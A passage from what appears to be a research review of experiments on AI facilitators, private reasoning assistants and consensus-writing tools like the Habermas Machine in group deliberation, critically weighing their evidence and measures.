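| Alex (AI Participant) | +0.06 | −0.15 | 16.4 |
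| Alex (Moderator) | +0.23 | −0.19 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | +0.15 | −0.19 | 16.6 |

Only the two moderators significantly increased the number of arguments each person used. But when Vuk and colleagues compared the AI moderator directly with the AI participant, the difference was not significant (p = 0.54). If the two labels worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. One version can pass the threshold for significance and another miss it even when their effects are similar, so these results don't show that a disclosed AI should introduce itself as a moderator rather than a participant.

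The two moderators without an AI label did better than the corresponding participants. But the moderators' messages also appeared in orange, so people may have responded to the colour and not the title of moderator.

The comparison between labelled and unlabelled bots is also uncertain. The AI-labelled moderator's effect was 0.08 standard deviations smaller than the unlabelled moderator's, and Vuk and colleagues conclude that disclosure made no significant difference. Their p-value of 0.57 implies a plausible range from about 0.35 smaller to 0.20 larger. Since the unlabelled moderator's effect was 0.23, the label might have cancelled it or nearly doubled it. The experiment shows that a bot openly labelled as AI can broaden a discussion, but it doesn't rule out that the label weakens the effect.

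The extra arguments may also have come directly from the bot. Groups with a bot used between 0.8 and 2.0 more arguments than groups without one, and the bot had posted up to three. The researchers excluded the bot's messages from the count but included any message in which a person repeated its point. In one chat, the bot suggested that AI could spot rare symptoms, and a participant replied "exactly" and added that AI would have much larger databases. Someone else then asked about nurses losing their jobs. That exchange might show people borrowing the bot's argument or thinking of new ones.

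Participants were less pleased than those in the charity experiment. In the second experiment, people with any version of the bot felt that members had less equal opportunities to contribute, although actual participation was as balanced as before. All versions except plain "Alex" also significantly reduced people's sense that the discussion was representative. One possible reason is that the bot chose at random from arguments the group had not yet raised, so its arguments often had little to do with what people were saying. The list also left out fringe opinions, and people who held them may have felt that the bot was reading out the official view.

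A forum could instead take the missing arguments from ordinary people. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues used a climate policy survey of more than 12,000 Dutch residents to build profiles of people with different views. In some sessions, DeepSeek-V4 identified a kind of person missing from the chat, showed the group a short profile of them, and raised an objection they might have, with evidence. In other sessions, it summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

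When the AI raised missing views, fewer people moved further in the direction their group already leaned than when it looked for common ground. But people were no more likely to move the other way, so the AI seems to have kept them where they were. This fits the theory that groups become more extreme when members hear arguments for only one side. The evidence is weak because the experiment involved just 16 students in four groups, and no group talked without an AI. Even if the result holds up, keeping people where they were is an improvement only if the group's initial leaning was no better than chance.

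### Drafting a statement between rounds

The facilitators described so far interrupted people during discussion. Dynamic Deliberation, which researchers tested on an online platform from Stanford and MIT, acts between rounds. As *Beyond Moderation* describes it, the AI drafts a statement that the group might agree on, and participants vote on it. The AI then suggests specific points to refine or extend in the next round. For example, a group discussing AI in schools might agree that teachers should be allowed to use it for lesson plans, then spend the next round discussing whether it should mark essays.

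This arrangement lets people finish a conversation before the AI intervenes, and the vote lets them reject a statement that misrepresents them. It also gives the AI a lot of control over the agenda. If a group spends each round building on points it nearly agrees on, it may never return to the objection that would have divided it.

The researchers report that participants preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and that the conversations were more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told The Stanford Daily that reactions to the groups' final petitions suggest AI can produce "higher quality results" (*HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, 2025). Participants' approval isn't enough to support that conclusion, because someone with extreme views may like a statement either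 because it deals with their concerns or because it is vague enough for everybody to accept. A better test of quality would be to have outsiders rate the petitions without knowing which groups had an AI. Asking participants what a petition commits them to would show whether they had agreed on the same thing.

### Rewording a junior member's dissent

In the other experiments, members had equal standing. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI could help someone disagree with their superiors. The 96 Korean participants formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a team leader or a contractor. The instructions encouraged the seniors to make a safe choice and the junior to make a bold one, and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus.

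Every group made one decision without an AI and one with GPT-4o. In half the groups, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior member could also send it a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own. The AI's other counterarguments were meant to keep the senior members from realising that anyone in the group disagreed.

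An AI relay made people in the minority feel less safe, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had predicted in 2025. On a 7-point scale, juniors rated their psychological safety at 4.25 without an AI, 4.08 when the AI only posted counterarguments, and 3.17 when it relayed their messages. They also felt more marginalised with the relay. The seniors' ratings hardly changed.

The evidence that the relay increased junior members' participation is weak, although the study's summary says it did. Juniors sent about as many messages as before. They typed more characters (709 on average, compared with 578 without an AI), but this difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors used the relay, so a few talkative people could have produced the difference.

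Interviews suggest why the relay made juniors feel worse. One junior had expected an opinion to get more recognition if the AI expressed it, and felt intimidated when that didn't happen. A senior admitted, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior watched the group dismiss their idea and could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs. They also had to wait up to eight messages for the AI to speak, and by then the discussion might have moved on.

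The seniors knew that an AI was taking part, but the researchers had told them that its messages came from the AI and had not mentioned the relay. This misleading label made the junior's argument easier to dismiss. An honest relay would label the message as a member's view. In a group of four, that would probably expose the junior, which Lee and colleagues were trying to avoid. A forum with hundreds of members could disclose the relay without revealing who had used it. Another experiment would have to test whether people would feel safer there.

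The AI that only posted counterarguments was more popular. Juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision than they had been without an AI. One said its objections made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But across the experiment, groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The AI seems to have made juniors feel better about being outvoted, which may be worth something but is different from making the seniors reconsider.

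### How the experiments compare

The experiments gave their groups different problems, and their AIs intervened at different times.

| Task | When the AI posted | What changed | What people felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best candidate | When a message scored above 70 | More groups agreed on the right answer | They liked the shared AI better than the private one |
| Divide donations | About once a minute | Agreement did not clearly rise, but some charities' shares moved | They preferred having an AI |
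| Discuss AI in health care | After 2, 5 and 8 minutes | People used more arguments if the bot was a moderator | They found most bot-assisted discussions less representative |
| Choose a leader or contractor | After every eight messages | Seniors still usually got their way | Juniors liked the counterarguments and disliked the relay |

The only gain in correct decisions came from a task in which members held different facts, as the theory of hidden profiles predicts. But the tasks differed in too many other ways to show that the split in information explains the results, and groups in the larger hidden-profile experiment shared more information without making better decisions. A fairer test would give the same problem to groups whose members all have every fact and to groups whose members hold different facts.

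Timing might matter too. The successful AI waited until a message seemed useful, while ArgumentBot and the AI devil's advocate followed a schedule. People complained about badly timed messages from the devil's advocate and from the facilitators in the charity experiment. In the charity experiment, 71 people wanted the summarising AI to interrupt less, although 39 wanted it to give more active guidance. None of these experiments varied the timing while keeping the messages the same. The hiring experiment's threshold of 70 came from a scoring guide and some pilot chats, and its researchers acknowledge that it needs proper testing.

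The choice of outcome affects the verdict more than either of these. ArgumentBot looks like a success when judged by the number of arguments and a failure when judged by its participants' ratings. The charity facilitators were popular but had no clear effect on agreement. A researcher who measured only one outcome in each study could have reached very different conclusions about AI facilitators, depending on which outcomes they chose.

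### Why a pleased group is weak evidence

Members of a group may have nearly the same experience whether the group decides well or badly. In both cases, the AI summarises the discussion, everyone has a say and nobody objects at the end. In the hiring experiment, 12 of the groups with the shared AI unanimously chose a wrong candidate. They could not tell from their agreement that a better candidate was available, because often a member had the facts that would have shown it on their sheet but had not shared them.

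Satisfaction is useful evidence of a good decision only if people are much more satisfied after good decisions than after bad ones. Among the groups that reached agreement with the shared AI, 68% chose the right candidate. If, for example, 90% of members were satisfied in the groups that chose correctly and 80% in the groups that chose wrongly, learning that a member was satisfied would raise the chance that their group was right from 68% to only 71%.

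The real ratings were no better as a guide to whether groups succeeded. People rated the shared facilitator above the private one on all eight questions about it, seven of them significantly, although groups succeeded equally often with each. They rated the group's discussion no higher with an AI than without one, even though far more of the groups with an AI succeeded.

Dissatisfaction can mislead as well. An AI that raises an awkward argument just as people are about to agree will annoy some of them, but that may be when it is most useful. A forum that dropped every unpopular facilitator could end up with one that summarises pleasantly and never challenges anyone. Ratings are still worth collecting, because the forum needs a facilitator that people are willing to use. But to find out whether the facilitator improves decisions, the forum would have to include some questions with known answers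 and ask each member for a private answer before and after the discussion, without rewarding agreement.

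## Experiments with steelmanning and questioning assistants

A facilitator posts in the shared chat, where everyone has to read its messages. An AI can instead work privately with one person and leave the posting to them. This prevents the AI from filling the thread with its own messages, but the other members can't see what it contributed.

Researchers have tried four exercises of this kind. Suppose a town wants to charge for Saturday parking, and Nadia, who opposes the charge, is about to join an online discussion about it.

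- She could read the AI's steelman of the other side: shop workers fill the free spaces by nine, so customers drive around and give up, and a small charge would free those spaces.
- She could argue for the charge herself, with the AI replying.
- She could answer questions about her own reasons. When the AI asks what she knows about who parks there on Saturdays and what she is assuming, she realises she has never seen any figures.
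- She could have a message reworded. She types "Only someone who never shops here would want this", and the AI suggests "I can see you want customers to find a space, but I'm worried they'd go to the retail park instead."

The AI supplies the reasons when it writes a steelman and the wording when it suggests a message. When it only asks questions, Nadia has to come up with both herself.

### Questions before a discussion

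The best evidence on questioning comes from Li and colleagues, who had some participants spend seven minutes with a preparation chatbot before their group discussions. The 1,173 Americans, in 391 groups of three, discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or federal funding for public broadcasters. For comparison, some groups prepared by answering the chatbot's questions alone in writing, and others watched an unrelated video.

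Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index than discussions after the video, and 0.27 higher than discussions after solitary writing. The 0.31 difference means about 62% of chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference.

The gain was larger (0.38 over the video) in groups with members on both sides of the policy. The 88 groups without opposing views showed almost no gain, but there were too few of them to rule out a gain as large as in the mixed groups. About three-quarters of these like-minded groups discussed public broadcasting, so the topic could explain part of the difference. The scoring may also contribute, because a message that mentions no counterargument gets zero for respecting counterarguments, even if nobody has made one. Like-minded groups therefore have fewer chances to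 score well.

### What the Discourse Quality Index rewards

The index rewards people for justifying their claims, treating others with respect and looking for consensus. A message could earn up to three points for linking its reasons to its conclusion and up to three for how it treated counterarguments.

None of the seven dimensions covers whether a message is true. Suppose someone in Nadia's discussion writes: "You make a good point about shop workers taking the spaces. But every town that brought in a charge lost half its shops, which would hurt pensioners who can't travel. Could the first two hours be free?" This would score well even if the writer had made up the claim about other towns. A message saying only "Takings fell 4% in last year's trial" would score badly even if it was accurate, because it doesn't connect the figure to a conclusion or to anything others have said. Respectful,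 well-argued discussion may well help people find mistakes, but the index doesn't measure whether it does.

The model's scores are also rough. When Li and colleagues had people score 108 messages, the human totals correlated fairly well with the model's (0.70), but the scores for respect towards groups barely correlated (0.05), partly because most messages got the same score. Random scoring errors tend to hide a difference between conditions rather than create one, so they don't explain the chatbot's effect.

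People's self-reports changed less. Just before the discussion, those who had used the chatbot reported a slightly better understanding of their opponents' reasons than those who had written alone (0.17 standard deviations) and slightly more empathy for them (0.15). After the group discussion, the difference in empathy remained, but the difference in understanding was no longer significant. Chatbot users also changed their minds earlier, with 30% shifting their rating of the policy before the discussion, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, however, opinions had moved about as far and in the same directions in all three conditions, which makes it unlikely that the chatbot was steering people towards a particular view.

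People who had to write alone about what they knew rated their understanding of the policy lower than people who had watched the video, as earlier research on overconfidence would predict. But they also took more extreme positions, which fits Mercier and Sperber's theory that people reasoning alone mostly collect support for what they already think.

### Socratic questions about guns and abortion

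*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments on Socratic dialogue, with about 5,000 people. In this kind of dialogue, an AI asks open-ended questions about a person's position without giving its own. In the first experiment, participants discussed whether to restrict gun purchases by people with mental illnesses. Participants with extreme positions became more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than after writing a paragraph alone, talking to an AI about their emotions, or having an AI correct their grammar.

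The second experiment compared the Socratic AI with the grammar checker on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate, and they were more willing to donate across party lines. The effect was largest on abortion, where Democrats and Republicans had initially agreed most. After a month, only some effects had lasted, and there was little sign of change on issues people had not discussed.

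According to the working paper, people's positions became more moderate with the AI because they considered more alternative perspectives, not because they argued better. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), which appears to be the plan for the first experiment, made the thoughtfulness of each person's argument a main outcome, scored from 0 to 6 for clarity, coherence and depth.

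Moderation is a doubtful measure of reasoning in any case, partly because the extreme answer to a factual question is sometimes correct. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the AI. In the Stanford experiments, the people who moved most had started out less confident and tended to take cues from political elites, which could reflect either open-mindedness or deference.

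Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed CONSIDER, a steelmanning assistant that argues the opposing side of a moral question one-to-one. It aims to help users work out what they value without having to moderate their views. The idea comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be right or partly right, and that even a wrong one helps people understand their own position. CONSIDER is still a prototype, and there is no experimental evidence yet that it helps users work out what they value.

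### Hearing the other side's case or making it

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people get more from hearing the opposing case or from making it themselves. They had 469 Americans argue with GPT-5.1 about an issue such as postal voting, and another 58 write an essay alone. They randomly assigned each person to argue for or against their own view, and the AI always took the side opposite the one assigned. For example, a supporter of postal voting who was assigned to oppose it argued with an AI that defended it.

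People who argued for their own view, and so heard the AI's case against it, moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view. Their feelings about people on the two sides also became more alike, by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers had predicted that arguing against one's own view would improve feelings more, as classroom debates had suggested.

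People who argued against their own view with the chatbot also reported, immediately afterwards, seeing things from the other side's perspective less than people who did so in an essay (by 0.53 standard deviations). Zhu and colleagues suspect that a knowledgeable-sounding AI defending people's real opinion discouraged them from reconsidering it. If so, an assistant that helped Nadia build the case for a parking charge, instead of attacking it, might do better. People who argued against themselves ended up with warmer feelings towards opponents when the AI looked for common ground than when it tried to win, which hints at this. But the experiment did not include an AI that helped with the assigned side, and 17% of the people told to argue against their own view never did.

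Two weeks later, 350 people from the AI and essay groups returned to repeat the exercise on a new topic. Those who had defended their own view no longer reported warmer feelings towards opponents. But they were now asked about opponents on the new topic, so their warmer feelings towards opponents on the first one could have lasted. A fall in political intolerance had also reversed completely.

People who had argued against their own views with the AI returned reporting a slightly stronger general tendency to take other people's perspectives than at the end of the first session (0.17 standard deviations). They may have kept thinking about arguments they had come up with themselves. The evidence is weak because the researchers had not planned the analysis, the comparison with the essay task relied on ten people, and this tendency did not change significantly over the study as a whole.

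### Blunt and receptive disagreement

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments on the tone an AI uses to present an opposing view. They ran them in early 2025 with 1,035 Americans and GPT-4o-mini, which was labelled as AI. It argued against each person's most extreme view on one of four issues, such as gun regulation. One version was blunt. Another was receptive, meaning it acknowledged the person's points, hedged its own and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

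Tone made no difference to how far opinions moved. Compared with the control group, views became less extreme by 0.28 standard deviations with the blunt AI and 0.27 with the receptive one. But compared with the blunt AI, the receptive AI left people 0.55 standard deviations warmer towards those who disagreed with them, and more willing to talk to such people. About half of that gap in warmth arose because the blunt AI left people colder than the chat about firefighters did.

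The receptive AI also raised intellectual humility, which the researchers measured by asking people whether they were open to information that might change their view. People's behavior is better evidence than these self-reports. They copied the AI's receptive style during the chat, but when they replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic a few minutes later, they wrote no more receptively than anyone else.

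Feelings towards opponents can also improve for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a Democrat or a Republican who agreed or disagreed with each of 1,983 people. When it played a member of the other party who agreed with them, people thought that party's position on the issue was closer to their own, and their feelings about the two parties became more similar. But the researchers had told the AI to agree regardless of what real members of the party thought, so people's picture of the other party may have become less accurate. Nearly all the effects of the conversations had disappeared a month later.

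It is also unclear how much a conversation adds to a written steelman. Argyle (2025) found that discussing an issue with an AI persuaded people little more than a single generic message did, and that persuasion had weaker and less consistent effects on people's tolerance of their opponents. A forum that wants members to know the other side's case might get much of the benefit from a short paragraph. It could also check that paragraph for errors, which it could not do for hundreds of private chats.

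### Rewording a message before it goes out

The earliest large experiment on suggested rewording took place in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three alternatives to a message they were about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The person could send or edit any of these, or keep the original. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

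Most of the benefit went to the assistant user's conversation partner. Partners of people who got at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher, mostly because they felt more understood and respected. They also became more willing to respect their opponents' right to a say, by 2.5 points, or about 6 points if the conversation lasted long enough for all four suggestions. People who used the assistant did not rate the conversation higher, though they too became more willing to give opponents a say. Neither person's views on gun laws changed more than in an ordinary chat. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining effects.

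This made conversations between real opponents more polite. But people can feel understood when they haven't been. If Nadia accepts a suggestion that begins "I can see you want customers to find a space", her opponent will think she has taken in the point about shop workers, when she may only have clicked a button.

A rewording tool can also change what a message says. Argyle and colleagues checked that the suggestions kept to the same topics, but a message can stay on topic and still take a different position. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that AI-assisted replies tend to adopt the position of the post they answer. Among people who already agree, a tool with this tendency would add to the agreement without anyone offering a new reason. A safer tool would show the original next to the suggestion and mark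 any change in the claim.

### Whether opponents would accept the steelman

An AI that misstates the other side's case teaches people to answer arguments nobody is making. Researchers can test a steelman by showing it to people who hold the view and asking whether they would accept it as their own. No published study seems to have tested a steelmanning assistant this way.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) is the closest experiment to a test of steelmanning. People state their position on a political question, read an AI's answer, and say whether it includes their view, whether it is biased against that view, and whether it is fair. This tests whether a balanced summary satisfies both sides. A steelman must also give the reasons that people who hold a view find most convincing, which a balanced summary can leave out.

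An assistant may misrepresent people's views when it argues on their behalf. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed American regulations with comments that people had submitted. Only 21% to 33% of the AI's claims made a point that any real commenter had made. More than half were about the same topics as real comments but made points that nobody had raised. The AI opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% of people's. An assistant that did the same might tell Nadia that supporters of the parking charge care about cost recovery, when they are really angry about the traffic outside the school.

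A steelman should at least contain the main reasons people have for holding a view. It can reasonably also include good arguments they have missed, so it is not necessarily bad if it differs a lot from what they say. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that when an AI lists many viewpoints, somebody must check the list against views that people actually hold or would defend.

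The Ideological Turing Test, in which a person gives the reasons for an opposing view and people who hold that view rate them, could provide both missing tests. Researchers could mix an AI's steelmen with reasons written by people who hold the view, then ask others who hold it to rate them all without knowing which the AI wrote. They could also ask Nadia to write the supporters' reasons herself after using the assistant, and have supporters rate those. The experiments with questioning and receptive chatbots instead relied on people's own ratings of how well they understood the other side or how open they were to it.

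### How much of the thinking the AI does

An assistant that improves a discussion could still leave its users worse at reasoning if it reasons for them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a warning sign from essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share that took no side was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on an AI to write the essay than among people who had no AI. Heavy users may have started with weaker opinions, but if they did have opinions, their essays often failed to express them, which in a forum would leave other members with no position to respond to.

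Li and colleagues designed their chatbot to avoid this. It wrote only two or three sentences at a time, could not search the web, and told people who asked for facts to look them up. The AI was absent from the later discussion, so people had to write their own arguments, and their justifications were 0.27 standard deviations better than those of people who had prepared alone. This is the best sign so far that an assistant can support people's reasoning without replacing it. It isn't conclusive, because the chatbot could also introduce an opposing consideration when that seemed useful, and some people may have just repeated it to their group. Comparing each person's private chat with their later messages would show how often this happened.

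In the Stanford experiments, people felt equally in charge of their thinking whether the AI had questioned their reasons or only corrected their grammar. But feeling in charge doesn't prove that they were, since someone who has absorbed an AI's suggestion may well remember it as their own idea.

Few studies test knowledge or accuracy after these exercises. Li and colleagues cite one from 2023, *Don't just tell me, ask me*, in which people judged the logic of arguments more accurately when an AI phrased its explanations as questions than when it stated them. Participants made these judgments individually, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to group discussion. The plan for the first Stanford experiment included two puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, set before and after the exercise, but two puzzles can detect only a large change.

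A forum could fill some of this gap with little effort, because most policy arguments rest on a few checkable facts. Before and after using the assistant, Nadia could estimate how many Saturday spaces shop workers occupy and say how sure she is. If people who answered the AI's questions made better estimates than people who spent the same seven minutes reading the council's parking survey, that would be evidence that the questions had improved more than the tone of the discussion.

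## Experiments with AI tools that write or find common ground

With a private assistant, each member still writes their own messages. Other tools write one text for the whole group, or search people's contributions for positions they share. These tools are good at finding agreement, but it is much less clear whether the people who agree have reasoned better, because the experiments mostly use political questions and measure success by how much people like the result.

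### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, a total that seems to include about 2,500 whose answers trained the system. Groups of about five spent around 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

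1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with extra training for this task, writes 16 candidate statements based on the opinions.
3. A smaller model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to get several winners, the members rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the group's favourite.
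5. Each member privately writes a critique of the favourite.
6. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements. The members rank these too, then choose between the best first draft and the best revision.

The members knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, so the AI was disclosed. They never exchanged messages with each other.

In a 2026 assessment of the system, Tessler and colleagues credit the predicted vote more than any other component for how strongly people endorsed the statements. The small model that predicted the rankings also did better than a much larger, newer model without the special training.

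### A small election

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares every pair of statements. If one statement beats each of the others, it wins. Suppose the system has three candidates for a group of three:

- A: "Sixteen-year-olds should get the vote, starting with local elections."
- B: "Let people vote from 16, but begin with council elections."
- C: "Keep the voting age at 18 and improve citizenship lessons."

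| Member | Predicted first choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran | A | B | C |
| Joan | B | A | C |
| Kofi | C | A | B |

Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie, although A and B mean nearly the same thing and two of the three members prefer either of them to C. A wins when the options are compared in pairs. Imran and Kofi rank it above B, and Imran and Joan rank it above C, so it beats each by two votes to one.

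A would have beaten C by the same margin if B had not existed. This protection against near-copies is important when one model writes all 16 candidates, because many of them will be alike. If a group of five counted only first choices, three versions of the same statement could get one vote each and lose to a rival with two. Sometimes the comparisons form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then picks the statement with the strongest chain of wins.

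This calculation does not depend on whether a statement is true. Suppose A also claimed that turnout had risen in every country that lowered its voting age. If Imran and Joan liked the claim, A would win whether or not it was true.

### What people preferred, and how their views moved

To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length (126 words on average, compared with 105).

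Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and more logical. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

This comparison had no critique round, so it shows only that the AI wrote more popular first drafts than amateurs did. Critiques later improved the AI's drafts, and they might have improved the human ones just as much. A professional mediator might also have done better.

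In three other sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first draft 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. To rule out the possibility that people simply favoured a text they had worked on, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had been given the critiques. People ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

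Views also moved closer together. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side of an issue from the percentage on the larger side, so a four-to-one split scored 60 and a unanimous group scored 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such switch in every five group discussions.

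Scores did not rise among 372 people who rated each other's written opinions without getting a group statement. But they could not reply to each other, so the result doesn't show what would have happened in an ordinary discussion. They also wrote no critiques, so they spent less time thinking about other people's views. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly after discussions in which they preferred the human mediator's statement to the AI's. A statement that people like may therefore bring them together whether a human or an AI writes it.

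### Minorities and a virtual citizens' assembly

A tool built to find agreement could succeed by siding with the majority. Tessler and colleagues tested for this with software that placed each opinion and statement on a line from one side of the issue to the other. Members in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The critique round evidently gave them another chance to influence the text.

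The measure is rough, since a person's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in people's ratings of their own stance. It also captures which way a statement leans, but not whether the statement includes the minority's reasons.

Members' own views tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. If people had changed sides at random, majorities would have shrunk more often than they grew, because they had more members to lose. Following the majority improves accuracy if the majority is usually right, but there was no way to check this with these questions.

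The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, they considered nine questions without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, support for making asylum easier from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%, while views on Brexit did not change.

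Those shifts don't all favour one political camp, which counts against a simple slant in the AI. The researchers also found no significant link between which way the statements leaned and which way people moved (p = 0.15), but the estimate pointed towards a link, so the AI may have had a modest influence. Every group in the assembly used the same AI, so without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether opinions moved because of the AI's wording, the other members' reasons or a second look at the question.

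### Endorsement and truth as goals

The researchers trained the system on statements that people had ranked highly or rated as well argued, and it chooses among its drafts by predicted agreement. It cannot check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. According to a sample description of the system in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), it gives participants no information and looks for common ground among people who are already informed.

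Picking the most appealing of many drafts can make this problem worse. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of containing a falsehood that the members would like. With 16 independent drafts, the chance that at least one contains such a falsehood is 81%, and a system that always chose the most appealing draft would choose that one. If the members can recognise and dislike falsehoods, the same process would reject drafts that contain them. The system therefore depends on what its members already know, and could amplify their mistakes as easily as their knowledge. Training for approval has a similar weakness, as the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues showed.

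Many questions are partly about values, and on those it makes sense to aim for a statement everyone can endorse, so truth can't simply replace endorsement as the goal. But policy statements usually make factual claims too. A forum could have someone check the claims in every draft and remove the false ones before the vote.

Researchers could test whether the process improves reasoning by including questions with known answers. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) points out that a known answer lets researchers distinguish agreement on the solution from agreement on an error. For example, groups could use the Habermas Machine on a hidden-profile problem, which the 2024 experiments did not try. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also calls for researchers to judge these systems by the quality of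 deliberation instead of users' satisfaction.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that panels of AI judges became less accurate when they had to agree. The loss was concentrated in panels where most judges had started with true beliefs. Accuracy in those panels fell from 93% to 82%, though the scoring may again explain part of the fall. The Habermas Machine doesn't require anyone to give in, but the result suggests that searching for agreement can make a group less accurate when most of its members were already right.

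### Whether vague wording wins agreement

People may all endorse a statement because each reads it differently. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, warns that a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may be popular but of poor quality. Its scoring guide therefore rates a statement's quality separately from its support.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements really are more popular. They measured ambiguity by asking whether a statement permits or prohibits particular actions. For example, "schools should use AI responsibly" might or might not permit a teacher to have an AI mark essays. If *x* is the average share of raters who think it does, then:

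disagreement = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

The result is 1 when raters split evenly, 0.36 when 90% of them agree and 0 when all of them agree. A statement's ambiguity is the average of this result over many such cases.

Dong and colleagues applied this to Habermas Machine statements on eight topics, using only groups that had begun with people on both sides. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer members strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness therefore seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without persuading opponents.

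The evidence is only correlational, and the raters were AIs playing people with different backgrounds. In a separate test on 20 university speech policies, their scores correlated moderately with those of human raters (0.48), but nobody compared AI and human ratings of the Habermas Machine's statements. The analysis still gives some reason to doubt that the system won agreement by being vague, but it cannot show whether the more specific statements were correct.

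### The designers' own doubts

In their 2026 assessment, which reports no new experiment, Tessler and colleagues worry that a system seeking endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. They also say that people would struggle to check a summary of 1,000 opinions and might not notice if the AI had invented some of them. Giving a model more opinions may not help much on its own. In a separate test of 18 models, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summary quality stopped improving after about 100 opinions.

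Tessler and colleagues suggest building agreement in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Anyone could inspect the statements at each stage. However, a minority's point could be lost at any stage. If such a point had an 80% chance of surviving each of the three stages, it would have about a 51% chance of reaching the final statement.

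The system may also predict some people's preferences less accurately than others', for example if they write in non-standard English. And it relies on people being sincere, although a member might learn to exaggerate an opinion to pull the statement in their direction. The designers propose showing members the predicted rankings so that they can correct them. This would help with inaccurate predictions, but it might encourage exaggeration by showing people how their words affect the result.

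Taking part in a deliberation would require effort even with a perfect mediator. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

### The critics and the replies

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as the necessary result of deliberation, so a discussion that ends in disagreement looks like a failure. On this reading, Habermas thought people should be open to agreement but did not have to reach it, and any outcome should remain open to challenge.

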